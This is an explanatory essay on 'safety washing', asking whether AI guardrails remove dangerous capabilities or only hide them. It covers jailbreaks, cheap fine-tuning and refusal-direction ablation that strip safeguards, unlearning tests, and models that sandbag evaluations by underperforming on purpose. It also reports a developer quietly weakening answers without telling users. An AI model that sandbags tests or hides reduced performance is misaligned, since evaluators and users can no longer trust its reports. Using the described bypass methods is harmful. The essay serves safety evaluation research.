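# "Safety washing" in AI companies: whether safety measures remove dangerous capabilities or only hide them

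## What critics mean by safety washing

Safety washing means presenting an AI product, or the company that makes it, as safer than it is. In 2026 critics aimed the charge mostly at guardrails, the measures that companies add to a chatbot so that it refuses dangerous requests, such as for help with a cyberattack. Posts that circulated in June 2026 called guardrails a smokescreen, arguing that they do not remove a dangerous capability and only hide it behind a brittle interface.

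One example came that month, when Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, had just released a model called Claude Fable 5. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) called it the "supposed safe version" of the company's Mythos model. He wrote that within days someone had got past the guardrails meant to keep people from using it for cyberattacks. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 the same month under US export controls and restored it on July 1, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The complaint is older than that episode and applies to more than one company. The month before, The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), an explainer for general readers, reported that all the leading developers build their guardrails with the same basic techniques,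 which are "surprisingly easy to break".

### How a model gets its abilities, and who can change them

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building an answer one token at a time. Numbers called weights, usually many billions of them, determine what the function does.

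A model's weights start out random. Training adjusts them in small steps so that the model predicts real text better, and a model that learns to predict chemistry textbooks and program code also learns a good deal of usable chemistry and programming. Nobody writes these abilities in by hand or can read a complete list of them from the weights afterwards, which is one reason arguments about what a model can really do are so hard to settle.

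Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen material. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions. Models usually learn to refuse dangerous requests at this stage, when developers show them such requests and reward them for refusing. The same set of weights ends up holding both the model's knowledge of chemistry and its habit of refusing dangerous questions about it, so anyone who can change the weights can try to change the habit without affecting the knowledge. Some safeguards sit outside the weights, such as a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous.

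Who can change the weights depends on how the company distributes the model. Most people use the best-known models by exchanging text with the company's servers, and the weights stay on those servers. The company can screen the text with classifiers, watch for suspicious use, close accounts and repair a safeguard the day after someone breaks it. An outsider who wants a forbidden answer has to find a prompt that produces one, known as a jailbreak.

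Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run them on their own machine. The user can fine-tune the model again and leave out any classifier that came with it, and the company cannot take the file back. eWeek's *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* reports on a Financial Times test of this. The test did not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, whose weights outsiders do not have, but eWeek also notes that users have manipulated both companies' models into answering prompts the companies forbid. Both kinds of model can fail, but attackers have far more access to an open-weight model, and critics who speak of "guardrails" in general often fail to distinguish the two.

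### Where the term comes from

The suffix "-washing" comes from "whitewash", a cheap white paint whose name had become a figure of speech for covering up faults by the 17th century. In 1986 Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" to describe companies that pretend to care about the environment. The standard example is the hotel bathroom notice that asks guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake, while the hotel saves on laundry. Animal welfare advocates use a later term, "humanewashing", for practices such as putting a picture of a rustic farm on a carton of eggs from a crowded industrial shed.

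Lizka Vaintrob brought the idea to a wider audience in AI safety in 2023. (She found after drafting her post that someone had already published a similar one.) She defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when it is not. Her list of tactics was about how companies behave:

- choosing a theory of safety that happens to be convenient and concentrating on it
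- saying "safety" while meaning other things the public might want from an AI, such as freedom from bias or hateful language
- setting up a safety team and showing it to journalists without giving it much power
- spreading the idea that people who worry about AI are crazy

She allowed that some of these might be better than doing nothing, but she worried that they lead other people to relax when they should be preparing for trouble, or to take jobs at companies they would otherwise avoid. A company that can get credit for safety by talking about it also has less reason to pay for actual safety work.

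Vaintrob's list does not include guardrails. In 2023 the charge was about public relations and priorities, so a company could be guilty of it without having built any safeguards. By June 2026 critics were applying it to guardrails themselves, which changed what they have to prove. A refusal that someone can get around is a technical weakness, and it is safety washing in her sense only if somebody has presented it as stronger than it is. Since 2024 some researchers have also used the term more narrowly, for presenting general gains in capability as progress in safety.

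### Able and willing

The technical half of the accusation depends on the difference between what a model can do and what it does when someone asks.

Fable 5 is a clear example of safety measures hiding a capability without removing it. As Lawfare explains, it is the same underlying model as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave stricter guardrails, renamed Fable and opened to general use. Mythos 5 may fully answer a question about breaking into a computer system that Fable 5 refuses, so the refusal does not show that the underlying model lacks the ability to answer.

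Some safety measures aim to remove a dangerous ability rather than block its use. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI developers set up, puts these measures in a separate category called "capability limitation". It defines the term as preventing a model from possessing knowledge or abilities that could enable harm, by altering its weights or its training. The examples are leaving dangerous material out of the training data, removing particular knowledge after training, and distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of an older one. Critics who say that no safety measure touches capability are therefore wrong about what developers attempt, however well those attempts work.

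*Position* (2026), which argues that capability control should be a separate goal from alignment, observes that most current fine-tuning pursues both at once. It points out that alignment, which means making a model follow human intentions and values, depends heavily on context. For example, the same explanation of a software flaw would help both an engineer trying to repair it and an attacker trying to exploit it. A well-aligned model would help the engineer and refuse the attacker, if it could tell them apart. The model has the ability to find the flaw in either case, so even very consistent good behaviour is poor evidence that an ability has been removed.

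People can also mistake a lack of capability for a safeguard. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may be unable to explain it. Users see the same refusal either way, so a company could take credit for a safeguard that isn't holding back any dangerous capability.

### Three claims inside one accusation

The June 2026 posts conflated three claims: that the dangerous capability is still in the model, that people can break the safeguard, and that the company misleads the public about either. Any of these can be true while the other two are false.

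Safety washing means misleading people about safety, which a company can do whether or not its model has a dangerous capability and whether or not its safeguards work. Suppose a company's chatbot refuses to explain how to make a certain poison. If the model knows the method, but the company says so on its website and years of attempts to extract the method have failed, the company has misled nobody. Nor has it misled anyone if it admits that it has barely tested its filter, and a student gets past the filter in an afternoon, only to receive a confident but useless answer because the model never learned the method. But if the company advertises a thousand hours of expert attacks on the filter that never took place, it is safety washing, even if the model doesn't know the method and the filter holds.

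Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers have to test the model with its refusals removed or bypassed to show that a capability remains, and they have to break a safeguard to show that it can be broken, preferably reporting how long it took. The charge of misleading people depends on what the company said and what it knew at the time, so experiments on the model can't settle it alone.

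For Fable 5, the claim about capability is true, and so is the claim about the safeguard, if Schneier's account is right. The charge of concealment is much weaker, because Anthropic had itself acknowledged most of what it is accused of hiding. Anthropic writes that it does not intend to block all cybersecurity work on Fable 5. It wants defenders to be able to scan their own code for vulnerabilities, but acknowledges that the same ability could be the first step of an attack, so its classifiers sort requests into four categories from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. In a passage quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, the company also says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust against jailbreaks and that it expects people to find some.

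A company that openly says the capability remains is not hiding it. Critics can still argue that the company should not have released the product, which may be the better argument, but it is a different one. Nor does open admission answer every complaint. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published a report about people who had repeatedly bypassed its safeguards. Millar (2026) writes in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that these people sought to carry out cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns and mass surveillance and to develop weapons, including biological ones, and that they often succeeded. Millar argues that the public statements of the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI are full of contradictions when compared with their own companies' reports. A company can tell the truth in its technical documents and still give a rosier impression elsewhere, and far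 more people encounter the product than read the documents.

One feature of Fable 5 strengthened the charge of misleading people. On June 10 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage, first noticed by Jonathon Ready, from the model's 319-page system card, the technical document that a developer publishes alongside a model. In the passage, Anthropic disclosed that it was limiting the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, such as requests about AI chip design, because recent models had become able to speed up their own development. Users would not be notified. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, objected to a "safety" measure that altered the model without telling the person using it. By June 11 Anthropic had changed course and put a classifier on these requests, as it did in its other safety domains.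 Lambert credited the company for its speed but said the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

This is an odd case for the critics' theory. Anthropic had disclosed the measure, so anyone who read that far into the card could learn of it. But a user who got a weakened answer had no way to know that it was weakened, and would conclude that the model could do no better. The public impression therefore understated the model's capability, and an outside tester who relied on those answers would have underestimated it too.

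### Whether anyone can guard a language model

In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, makes a stronger claim than the June posts did. He attributes the problem to generative AI itself, not to Anthropic or careless engineering: "Next-token predictors simply aren't built for safety." In January 2024, he and Katie Conrad argued that virtually any guardrail ends up either too restrictive or too permissive, and that none so far had found the middle. He believes this is still true. He concludes that society must either curtail language models until a better technology turns up or live with the consequences.

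The first half of this claim has some merit. A model's output is probabilistic, and fine-tuning makes a forbidden answer unlikely but not impossible. If a safeguard fails once in a thousand attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, which is 0.1 percent for one attempt and about 63 percent for a thousand. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which improves their chances. *Position*, which argues for separate capability control, accepts much the same point. It lists the probabilistic nature of current methods among the limits of its proposal, though it predicts significant progress anyway.

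Tightening the guardrail also has a drawback, which is the other side of Marcus's dilemma. The Algorithmic Bridge argues that a company that cannot tolerate a jailbreak will always err towards caution, because a request can be phrased in endless ways, and that its ordinary users will face overly conservative restrictions as a result.

It is less clear that next-token prediction is to blame. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* traces the same two kinds of error to missing context. The model has no information about who is asking or what they will do with the answer, so it blocks some harmless people and helps some dangerous ones. A human expert answering anonymous letters would have the same problem. If that diagnosis is right, so would Marcus's better technology. AI as Normal Technology proposes putting defences where attackers use the output. For phishing emails,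 that means email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, which have had a couple of decades to improve and work the same whether a person or a model wrote the message. How well this works for other kinds of harm depends on whether they pass through a checkpoint as good as a spam filter.

Marcus's second step, from "imperfect" to "curtail it or live with the consequences", needs more support than he gives it. Security people have long objected to arguments of this form. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says effective security aims to raise the burden of an attack, or the burden the attacker expects, not to make attacks impossible. People are right to lock their doors even though a skilled burglar can open most locks. Similarly, a safeguard that takes an expert several days to defeat may stop nearly everyone who would have misused the model on a whim. The thousand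 attempts in the arithmetic above are a serious obstacle if the company closes the account after the tenth.

The reply has merit, but its strength depends on how much effort it takes to break a safeguard, how many would-be attackers can manage that effort, and how much harm one success does. It also assumes that people know the safeguards can be broken, since a public that believes the danger is gone will not prepare for a break. Later attackers also need less effort than the first. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can copy it until the company notices and fixes the flaw, which it can do because the model runs on its own servers. If someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and shares the copy, the next user only has to download it, and the company cannot repair it.

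## How to tell a missing capability from a withheld one

A refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have answered, so the obvious test is to remove the refusal. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes software that does this for open-weight models. They call the difference between a model with and without its safeguards the "safety gap".

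### The safety gap

Ideally, testers would put realistic dangerous requests to a model and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They measure two simpler things and multiply them:

usable dangerous capability = accuracy on a hazard test × compliance rate

The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Testers calculate the product with the safeguards in place and again after removing them. The safety gap is the second figure minus the first.

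The toolkit measures accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are related to dangerous knowledge but harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit records which letter, A, B, C or D, the model is most likely to begin its answer with, before the model writes anything, so it gets an answer even from a model that is about to refuse. To measure compliance, it uses 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and a separate AI system judges whether each reply complied.

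FAR.AI ran this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion). The researchers removed safeguards in two ways, by brief fine-tuning and by editing the weights directly, which needs no training. The table gives the biology results for Llama-3 before and after fine-tuning on 51 examples. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded scores.

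| Llama-3 model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Usable capability, before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

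Accuracy hardly changes, so the fine-tuning taught these models almost no biology. The knowledge must already have been there, and Meta's safety training had mostly affected whether the models would output it. The fine-tuning data didn't have to be deliberately harmful. After fine-tuning on 1,000 samples with only safe responses, the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 86 percent of the biology requests.

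As the models grow, their usable capability without safeguards roughly doubles, while with safeguards it stays low and shows no steady trend. Larger models know more, but most of them still refuse, so a developer who tests only the version it plans to release would miss the growth. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes for this reason that companies publish both measurements.

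The gap between compliance before and after safeguards are removed can mislead on its own. It dips at 70 billion parameters because that model already complied with 18 percent of requests before fine-tuning, which left less room for an increase. In a more extreme case, the half-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 74 percent of the biology requests before fine-tuning and 51 percent after, so its gap is negative. The gap widens by 57 percentage points between the 1.5-billion and 72-billion Qwen models, but more than half of that is because the larger model refused more requests before fine-tuning. A small gap can therefore mean either that the model has little dangerous capability or that its safeguards were poor. The compliance rate after removal is a better guide to how dangerous the model could be.

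The product is also only a proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. It combines willingness to answer one set of questions with knowledge measured on another, so it overstates the danger if a model does worse on the dangerous questions than on the harmless ones. Removing safeguards can also damage the model. On harmless trivia, fine-tuning cut the quality score of the 1-billion-parameter model from 80 to 58 percent and that of the 405-billion-parameter model from 97 to 92 percent, while the direct edit caused hardly any loss. The results could also understate the danger. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) lists among its limitations small datasets and the use of only two ways to remove safeguards, so a more determined attacker might get more out of the same models.

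### Two models that look equally safe

The toolkit uses raw accuracy, which overstates the capability of weak models. On a four-choice test, a model that guesses at random scores 25 percent. If it also complies with every request, its usable capability comes out at 0.25, even though it is only guessing. The usual correction is (a − 0.25)/0.75, where a is the raw accuracy. Guessing then gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1.

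Hypothetical Model A scores 70 percent on the hazard test, or 0.60 after correction, and complies with 5 percent of harmful requests, so its usable capability is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. Hypothetical Model B scores 27 percent, or about 0.027 after correction, and complies with 95 percent of harmful requests, so its usable capability is about 0.025. A company could truthfully report nearly the same low usable capability for both.

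With the safeguards removed, Model A scores 69 percent and complies 95 percent of the time, so its usable capability rises to 0.56. Model B stays at 0.025. The safeguards were withholding a great deal of Model A's capability, but Model B had little to begin with. Model B's two points above guessing may be due to chance, because the standard error of a pure guesser's score on a 1,000-question test is about 1.4 points.

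Without the correction, A would start at 0.035 and B at 0.26, so B would wrongly look seven times as dangerous as A.

A model that knows no biology can still score above the 25 percent expected from random guessing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology part of WMDP, or 0.28 after correcting for guessing. To deal with this, they removed every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a second version, with 1,076 questions, in which they hid the list of choices and measured the probability the model gave each answer separately, so that it couldn't compare them.

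Model B's developer might say that the model once had the dangerous knowledge and lost it through unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove particular knowledge or skills. Removing B's refusals doesn't test that claim, because B's safety gap could be close to zero whether the unlearning erased the knowledge or only made it hard to reach.

### What would count as removal

Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" should guarantee. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve the word for one guarantee. A developer specifies a set of documents, F, to remove from the training data, D. Unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on D without F. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between the distributions of models that each procedure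 would produce, and these may differ only by a stated tolerance.

On this definition, a model has not unlearned F if it has merely learned to refuse questions about F, or if its internal processing of those questions has become scrambled. Yoon, Jun and No would call the methods that produce these results alignment, suppression, editing or obfuscation, depending on what the method does. They object that a model can score well on many benchmarks simply by failing to give the right answer. A model that refuses everything does very well on such a benchmark, but a model that had never seen F would guess, sometimes correctly, and would answer properly if the same information appeared elsewhere in its training data.

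The definition suits copyright and privacy disputes better than it suits safety. If a dangerous skill can be learned from thousands of documents and F contains only some of them, a developer could unlearn F perfectly and still have a dangerous model. A safety claim needs a comparison with a model that never saw material *of that kind*. Such models are rare, because retraining a modern language model from scratch is computationally infeasible for most purposes. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that evaluations usually rely on proxies instead, which do not verify that anything has been removed from inside the model. O'Brien and colleagues did train comparison models from scratch, but these had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

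### Questions that need the skill

A model can fail every question on a test and still have the skill needed to answer them. Yoon, Jun and No imagine a company that trains its model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and then has to make the model unlearn them. If the evaluation only checks whether the model can answer the same problems, the model can pass by refusing them. They recommend also testing it on difficult problems from outside the forget set (the data to be unlearned), which show whether the model still has the general skill.

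Single facts can survive in a similar way. A model that no longer recalls a king's year of birth can still work it out by subtracting his age at his coronation from the year of the coronation. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that facts often remain recoverable this way after unlearning. The paper's method maps the related facts a particular model still holds, then looks for chains of reasoning that lead back to the deleted one. Asking the model for the deleted fact directly would not reveal these chains.

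The format of the questions also matters. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compares twelve unlearning methods and concludes that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates their success, partly because it doesn't measure what the model writes in free-form answers.

If the model solves the new tasks, it has the skill, but the skill may not have come from the material the developer tried to remove. A strong general reasoner may work out parts of a dangerous problem without having read about it, and a comparison model that never saw the material might do just as well. In that case, the unlearning may have removed everything it could, but the model would still be dangerous.

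### The cost of relearning

Testers can also retrain a model briefly on the material that its developer claims to have removed and see how quickly the ability returns. It is hard to decide what counts as quick, because any model can learn some biology from biology texts. Deeb and Roger point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) that the number of training steps needed to recover an ability means little without a reliable baseline.

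One test is to train the model on the dangerous material and compare how quickly it learns with a model that never saw that material. Suppose the model that never saw it needs 5,000 steps to reach a certain score. If the tested model needs only 50, most of the knowledge was probably still in its weights. If it also needs about 5,000, that is good evidence that the knowledge was absent. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) shows why this comparison is necessary. A model that had seen the forbidden material was trained to imitate the outputs of one that hadn't, and matched them closely, but it still relearned the material much faster.

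Retraining can also spoil the test by teaching the model what it is supposed to have lost. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, and recommends keeping that information to a minimum.

Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by splitting the removed facts into two groups. They retrain the model on one group and test it only on the other. One of their datasets consists of 20th-century events and the years in which they happened. Learning the year of one event is little help in guessing the year of another, so if training on four-fifths of the dates brings back the remaining fifth, the model must have held those dates already. The measure they report is a recovery rate:

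recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the untrained facts ÷ accuracy of the original model on the same facts

The original model and the unlearned model go through the same retraining before the test. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the original's, and a rate near 1 means the unlearning hid the facts. For knowledge from the original training, Deeb and Roger found a recovery rate of at least 88 percent with every unlearning method they tried.

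They also give an exact criterion for removal. Let Y be an answer that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the model's weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if and only if the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) is zero. The weights then contain no information about the answer, so they would not be predictably different if the other year had been correct. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so the retraining test serves as an estimate.

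Two checks suggest that the estimate is reasonable. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays, its accuracy on the birthdays they held back was at most 31.2 percent, so the retraining leaked little information. They also taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 percent, although the birthdays were still stored in the first half, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83 percent.

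The test can still miss hidden information. Deeb and Roger expect that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, recovering some facts might not bring back the others. The test also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, which is hard to divide into independent facts. And some developers train models to be difficult to fine-tune, which makes relearning harder without removing anything. Deeb and Roger tested one such method and recovered the information after searching more extensively for good training settings. A measure of how hard relearning is therefore reflects only the easiest way anyone has found so far.

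### Supplying the information in the prompt

If a model lacks only information, giving it that information should help. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by asking models 1,000 biology questions, with and without the relevant research abstract. A non-expert could answer the questions easily with the abstract but would struggle without it.

When given the abstract, models trained on data without the dangerous material did well, as did the unfiltered comparison model. The filtered models could still read a passage and use what it said. Models with circuit breaking, a safeguard that uses further training to disrupt a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, did badly even though the abstract contained the answer. An ordinary model of the same size could find the answer in the text, so missing facts can't explain the failure. Something was stopping the models with circuit breaking from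 using information they had just received.

If a model fails even with the text supplied, that is a sign of a block, which someone may be able to undo, so failure is not necessarily the safer result. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the defences they tested held up against fine-tuning combined with the supplied text.

The success of the filtered models matters less when the text is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool could supply the information, a person could usually use the same tool directly, so the model may add little uplift, meaning help beyond what other sources provide. That seems right for simple lookup, but it is less reassuring if the person can find the papers and not understand them, because language models are good at explaining difficult papers.

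### Looking inside the model

All the tests so far depend on what the model produces. Researchers would like to read its knowledge directly from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from the activations. A probe can miss information that is in the weights but doesn't show up in the activations for a given prompt. Deeb and Roger mention a kind of unlearned model on which probes score poorly while jailbreaks still work.

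In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) give a model a question about a particular person or fictional world, then the same question with the identifying details removed, and subtract one set of activations from the other. They expect the differences from many such questions to point in similar directions if the model has knowledge of the subject, and to scatter if it doesn't. In ten models, they compared Harry Potter, which nearly every model has learned about, with authors invented for a benchmark, whom no model could have learned about. All nine of their measures separated the two.

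The contrast between one of the most famous stories in the world and people who don't exist is an easy one, though, and real claims about removal involve partial and technical knowledge. Peleg and colleagues also tested whether scatter in models after unlearning predicted how well attackers could recover the knowledge. For one attack, which puts examples in the prompt, more scatter was associated with less recovery, with a rank correlation of about −0.5 across roughly 45 runs. That leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the ranks unexplained. The direction of the relationship also depended on the attack. Measurements like these could help testers decide which models to examine first, but I would not certify a model based on them.

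### One success outweighs many failures

All these tests are better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. If a model does something dangerous even once, and neither luck nor reteaching explains it, the model is capable of it. If it fails, it may be incapable, or the testers may have tested it badly. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a test can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound.

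One example is a test of finding and exploiting a common kind of software flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5 percent of the cases. A different team then gave the model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that supplies tools and organises the work in steps, without changing its weights. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71 percent of the flaws on a single attempt, and all of them when it could try several times. Someone who read only the first result would have concluded that the model was nearly harmless in this area.

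Repeating the same kind of test doesn't show whether a capability is missing or withheld. If a model fails 300 independent attempts in a row, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below about 1 percent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. But that limit applies only to the tasks, prompts and tools tested, and the model could still succeed with scaffolding developed later.

A developer can still make a reasonable case that a capability is missing. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) recommends fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations of the task, which it describes as the best available check for hidden abilities. If the model still can't do the task, that is much stronger evidence than a failed prompt. It isn't conclusive, because there may have been too few demonstrations, or the model may be able to do the task only by a method the demonstrators didn't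 use. The paper therefore also recommends a margin of safety, which developers can show by testing the model on easier versions of the task. For example, a model that can't find a simple software flaw when told which file to check is probably far from being able to carry out a cyberattack alone.

Perfect proof may also be unnecessary. Barnett and Thiergart note that testers can rule out misuse without finding everything a model could ever do, as long as they are better at getting dangerous work out of it than the people who would misuse it. A company that keeps its weights secure has an advantage because its testers can fine-tune the model or use a helpful-only version, one without refusals, and outsiders can't. That advantage disappears once the weights are public, and attackers can keep trying for years after the testers have finished.

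### Models that do worse in tests

A capability can look missing when it isn't because testers fail to bring out the model's best performance (weak elicitation), or because the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly (sandbagging). A model that recognises a test may also refuse more often than it does in ordinary use, which lowers the measured compliance rate. Both factors in the safety gap formula would then be too low.

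Sandbagging is difficult to study because researchers need models they know are holding back. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two established ways to produce them. Researchers either tell an ordinary model to underperform and give it a reason, or train a model to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a secret password. Fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers is the most common remedy for sandbagging, and a strong one.

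Fine-tuning is less certain to work on a model that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back because of goals they have developed or reasoning they do during the test. Fine-tuning also requires correct answers to train on, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have none for abilities beyond those of any human, such as finding a type of software flaw nobody has discovered yet.

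Developers can produce the same effect without the model acting strategically, as Anthropic did with its silent limits on Fable 5. Outside tests of a company's model depend on the company disclosing such limits.

The table shows how to interpret each result, assuming that the testers made a serious effort to elicit the capability and that any comparison model is similar in size and general ability.

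| Result | What it shows about removal or concealment |
|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high and compliance rises when testers remove the safeguards | The capability was concealed. |
| Accuracy is near guessing both before and after | The knowledge may be missing, or unlearning may have hidden it. More tests are needed. |
| The model fails the original questions but solves new tasks that need the same skill | The skill remains. Only particular answers are gone or suppressed. |
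| The model relearns much faster than one that never saw the material | Much of the knowledge was still in the weights. |
| The model relearns about as slowly as one that never saw the material | This is strong evidence of removal, unless the developer has made the model hard to retrain. |
| Retraining on some of the removed facts brings back others that nobody could infer from them | The facts were concealed. |
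| The model succeeds once it has the information in the prompt | The facts were missing or out of reach, but the skill of using them remains. |
| The model fails even with the information, and a comparison model succeeds | Something is blocking or disrupting the skill. Missing facts alone can't explain the failure. |
| Activations resemble those for a subject the model knows | The knowledge may remain. This is a reason to test further. |
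| Better tools or prompts produce a success after many failures | The capability was there, and the earlier tests were too weak or the model was holding back. |

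## Refusal training

Most developers teach refusals in several rounds, during the fine-tuning that turns a predictor of text into an assistant.

### How a model learns to refuse

In the first round, people or another AI model write thousands of requests along with the replies the developer wants. Most are ordinary questions with helpful answers, and some are dangerous requests followed by a short refusal. The model learns to predict these replies token by token. After each batch, the training program calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the probability of the example replies, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those replies more likely. Eventually the model also refuses requests that resemble the dangerous examples without matching any of them.

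Examples are a poor way to teach a model which requests to refuse, so developers usually add preference ratings. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a rater (a person, or an AI model with written guidelines) picks the better one. The rater should pick the refusal if the prompt asks for a poison recipe, but the answer if it asks which cleaning products are unsafe to mix.

People can't rate every reply, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. It gives each reply a score r, and a standard formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater would prefer reply A to reply B:

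P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the refusal scores 2 and the recipe scores −1, the formula gives about 95 percent.

Next comes reinforcement learning. The model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Without a constraint, the model tends to drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the training maximises

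average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. Some developers pursue the same goal without a reward model by training directly on the pairs of replies. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they reply, and developers can reward them for comparing the request with a written policy in that reasoning.

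### Why the knowledge stays

Training maximises a quantity that depends only on the model's replies. A model that knows the recipe and refuses earns the same reward as one that never knew it and refuses, so removing the knowledge brings no extra reward. Training also somewhat favours keeping it, because raters want good answers to harmless chemistry questions, which draw on much of the same knowledge, and the penalty discourages large changes. The model also needs to know something about poisons to recognise a request for one.

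Refusal training may change even the model's willingness to answer only near the start of a reply, because the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose a harmful reply starts with "Sure", which has a probability of 0.5, and training has to make the reply a million times less likely. Cutting the probability of "Sure" to 0.0000005 is enough, even if every later probability stays the same. The model then almost never writes the rest of that reply during training, so the reward model has almost no such replies to penalize.

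*SafeThinker* (2026) puts the result as a formula. After the first T₀ tokens of a reply, the probabilities are roughly those of the model before safety training:

p_θ(x_t | x_<t) ≈ p_θ₀(x_t | x_<t) for t > T₀

Here x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is all the text before it, and θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after safety training. Researchers call this shallow alignment. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to the way models generate each token to fit the text before it. A reply therefore tends to continue as it started, whether as a refusal or an answer. The paper argues that this consistency creates weaknesses beyond the opening words, and that training should teach a model to recover at any point in a reply.

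### What researchers found in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a commercial OpenAI model on ten harmful examples through the company's own service. This removed much of the model's safety behaviour and cost a few dollars at most. The same year Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used one graphics card and less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to about 1 percent.

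Qi and a different group of colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mostly affected the first few tokens of a reply. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites related work in which refusals typically appeared within the first 20 tokens. If a reply gets past those tokens without a refusal, the training does little to stop the model from complying.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal in models' internal activations. A model's activations at any point can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers found the average position for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and took the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. When they removed this direction from the activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests began to answer them.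 When they added it, the models refused harmless requests.

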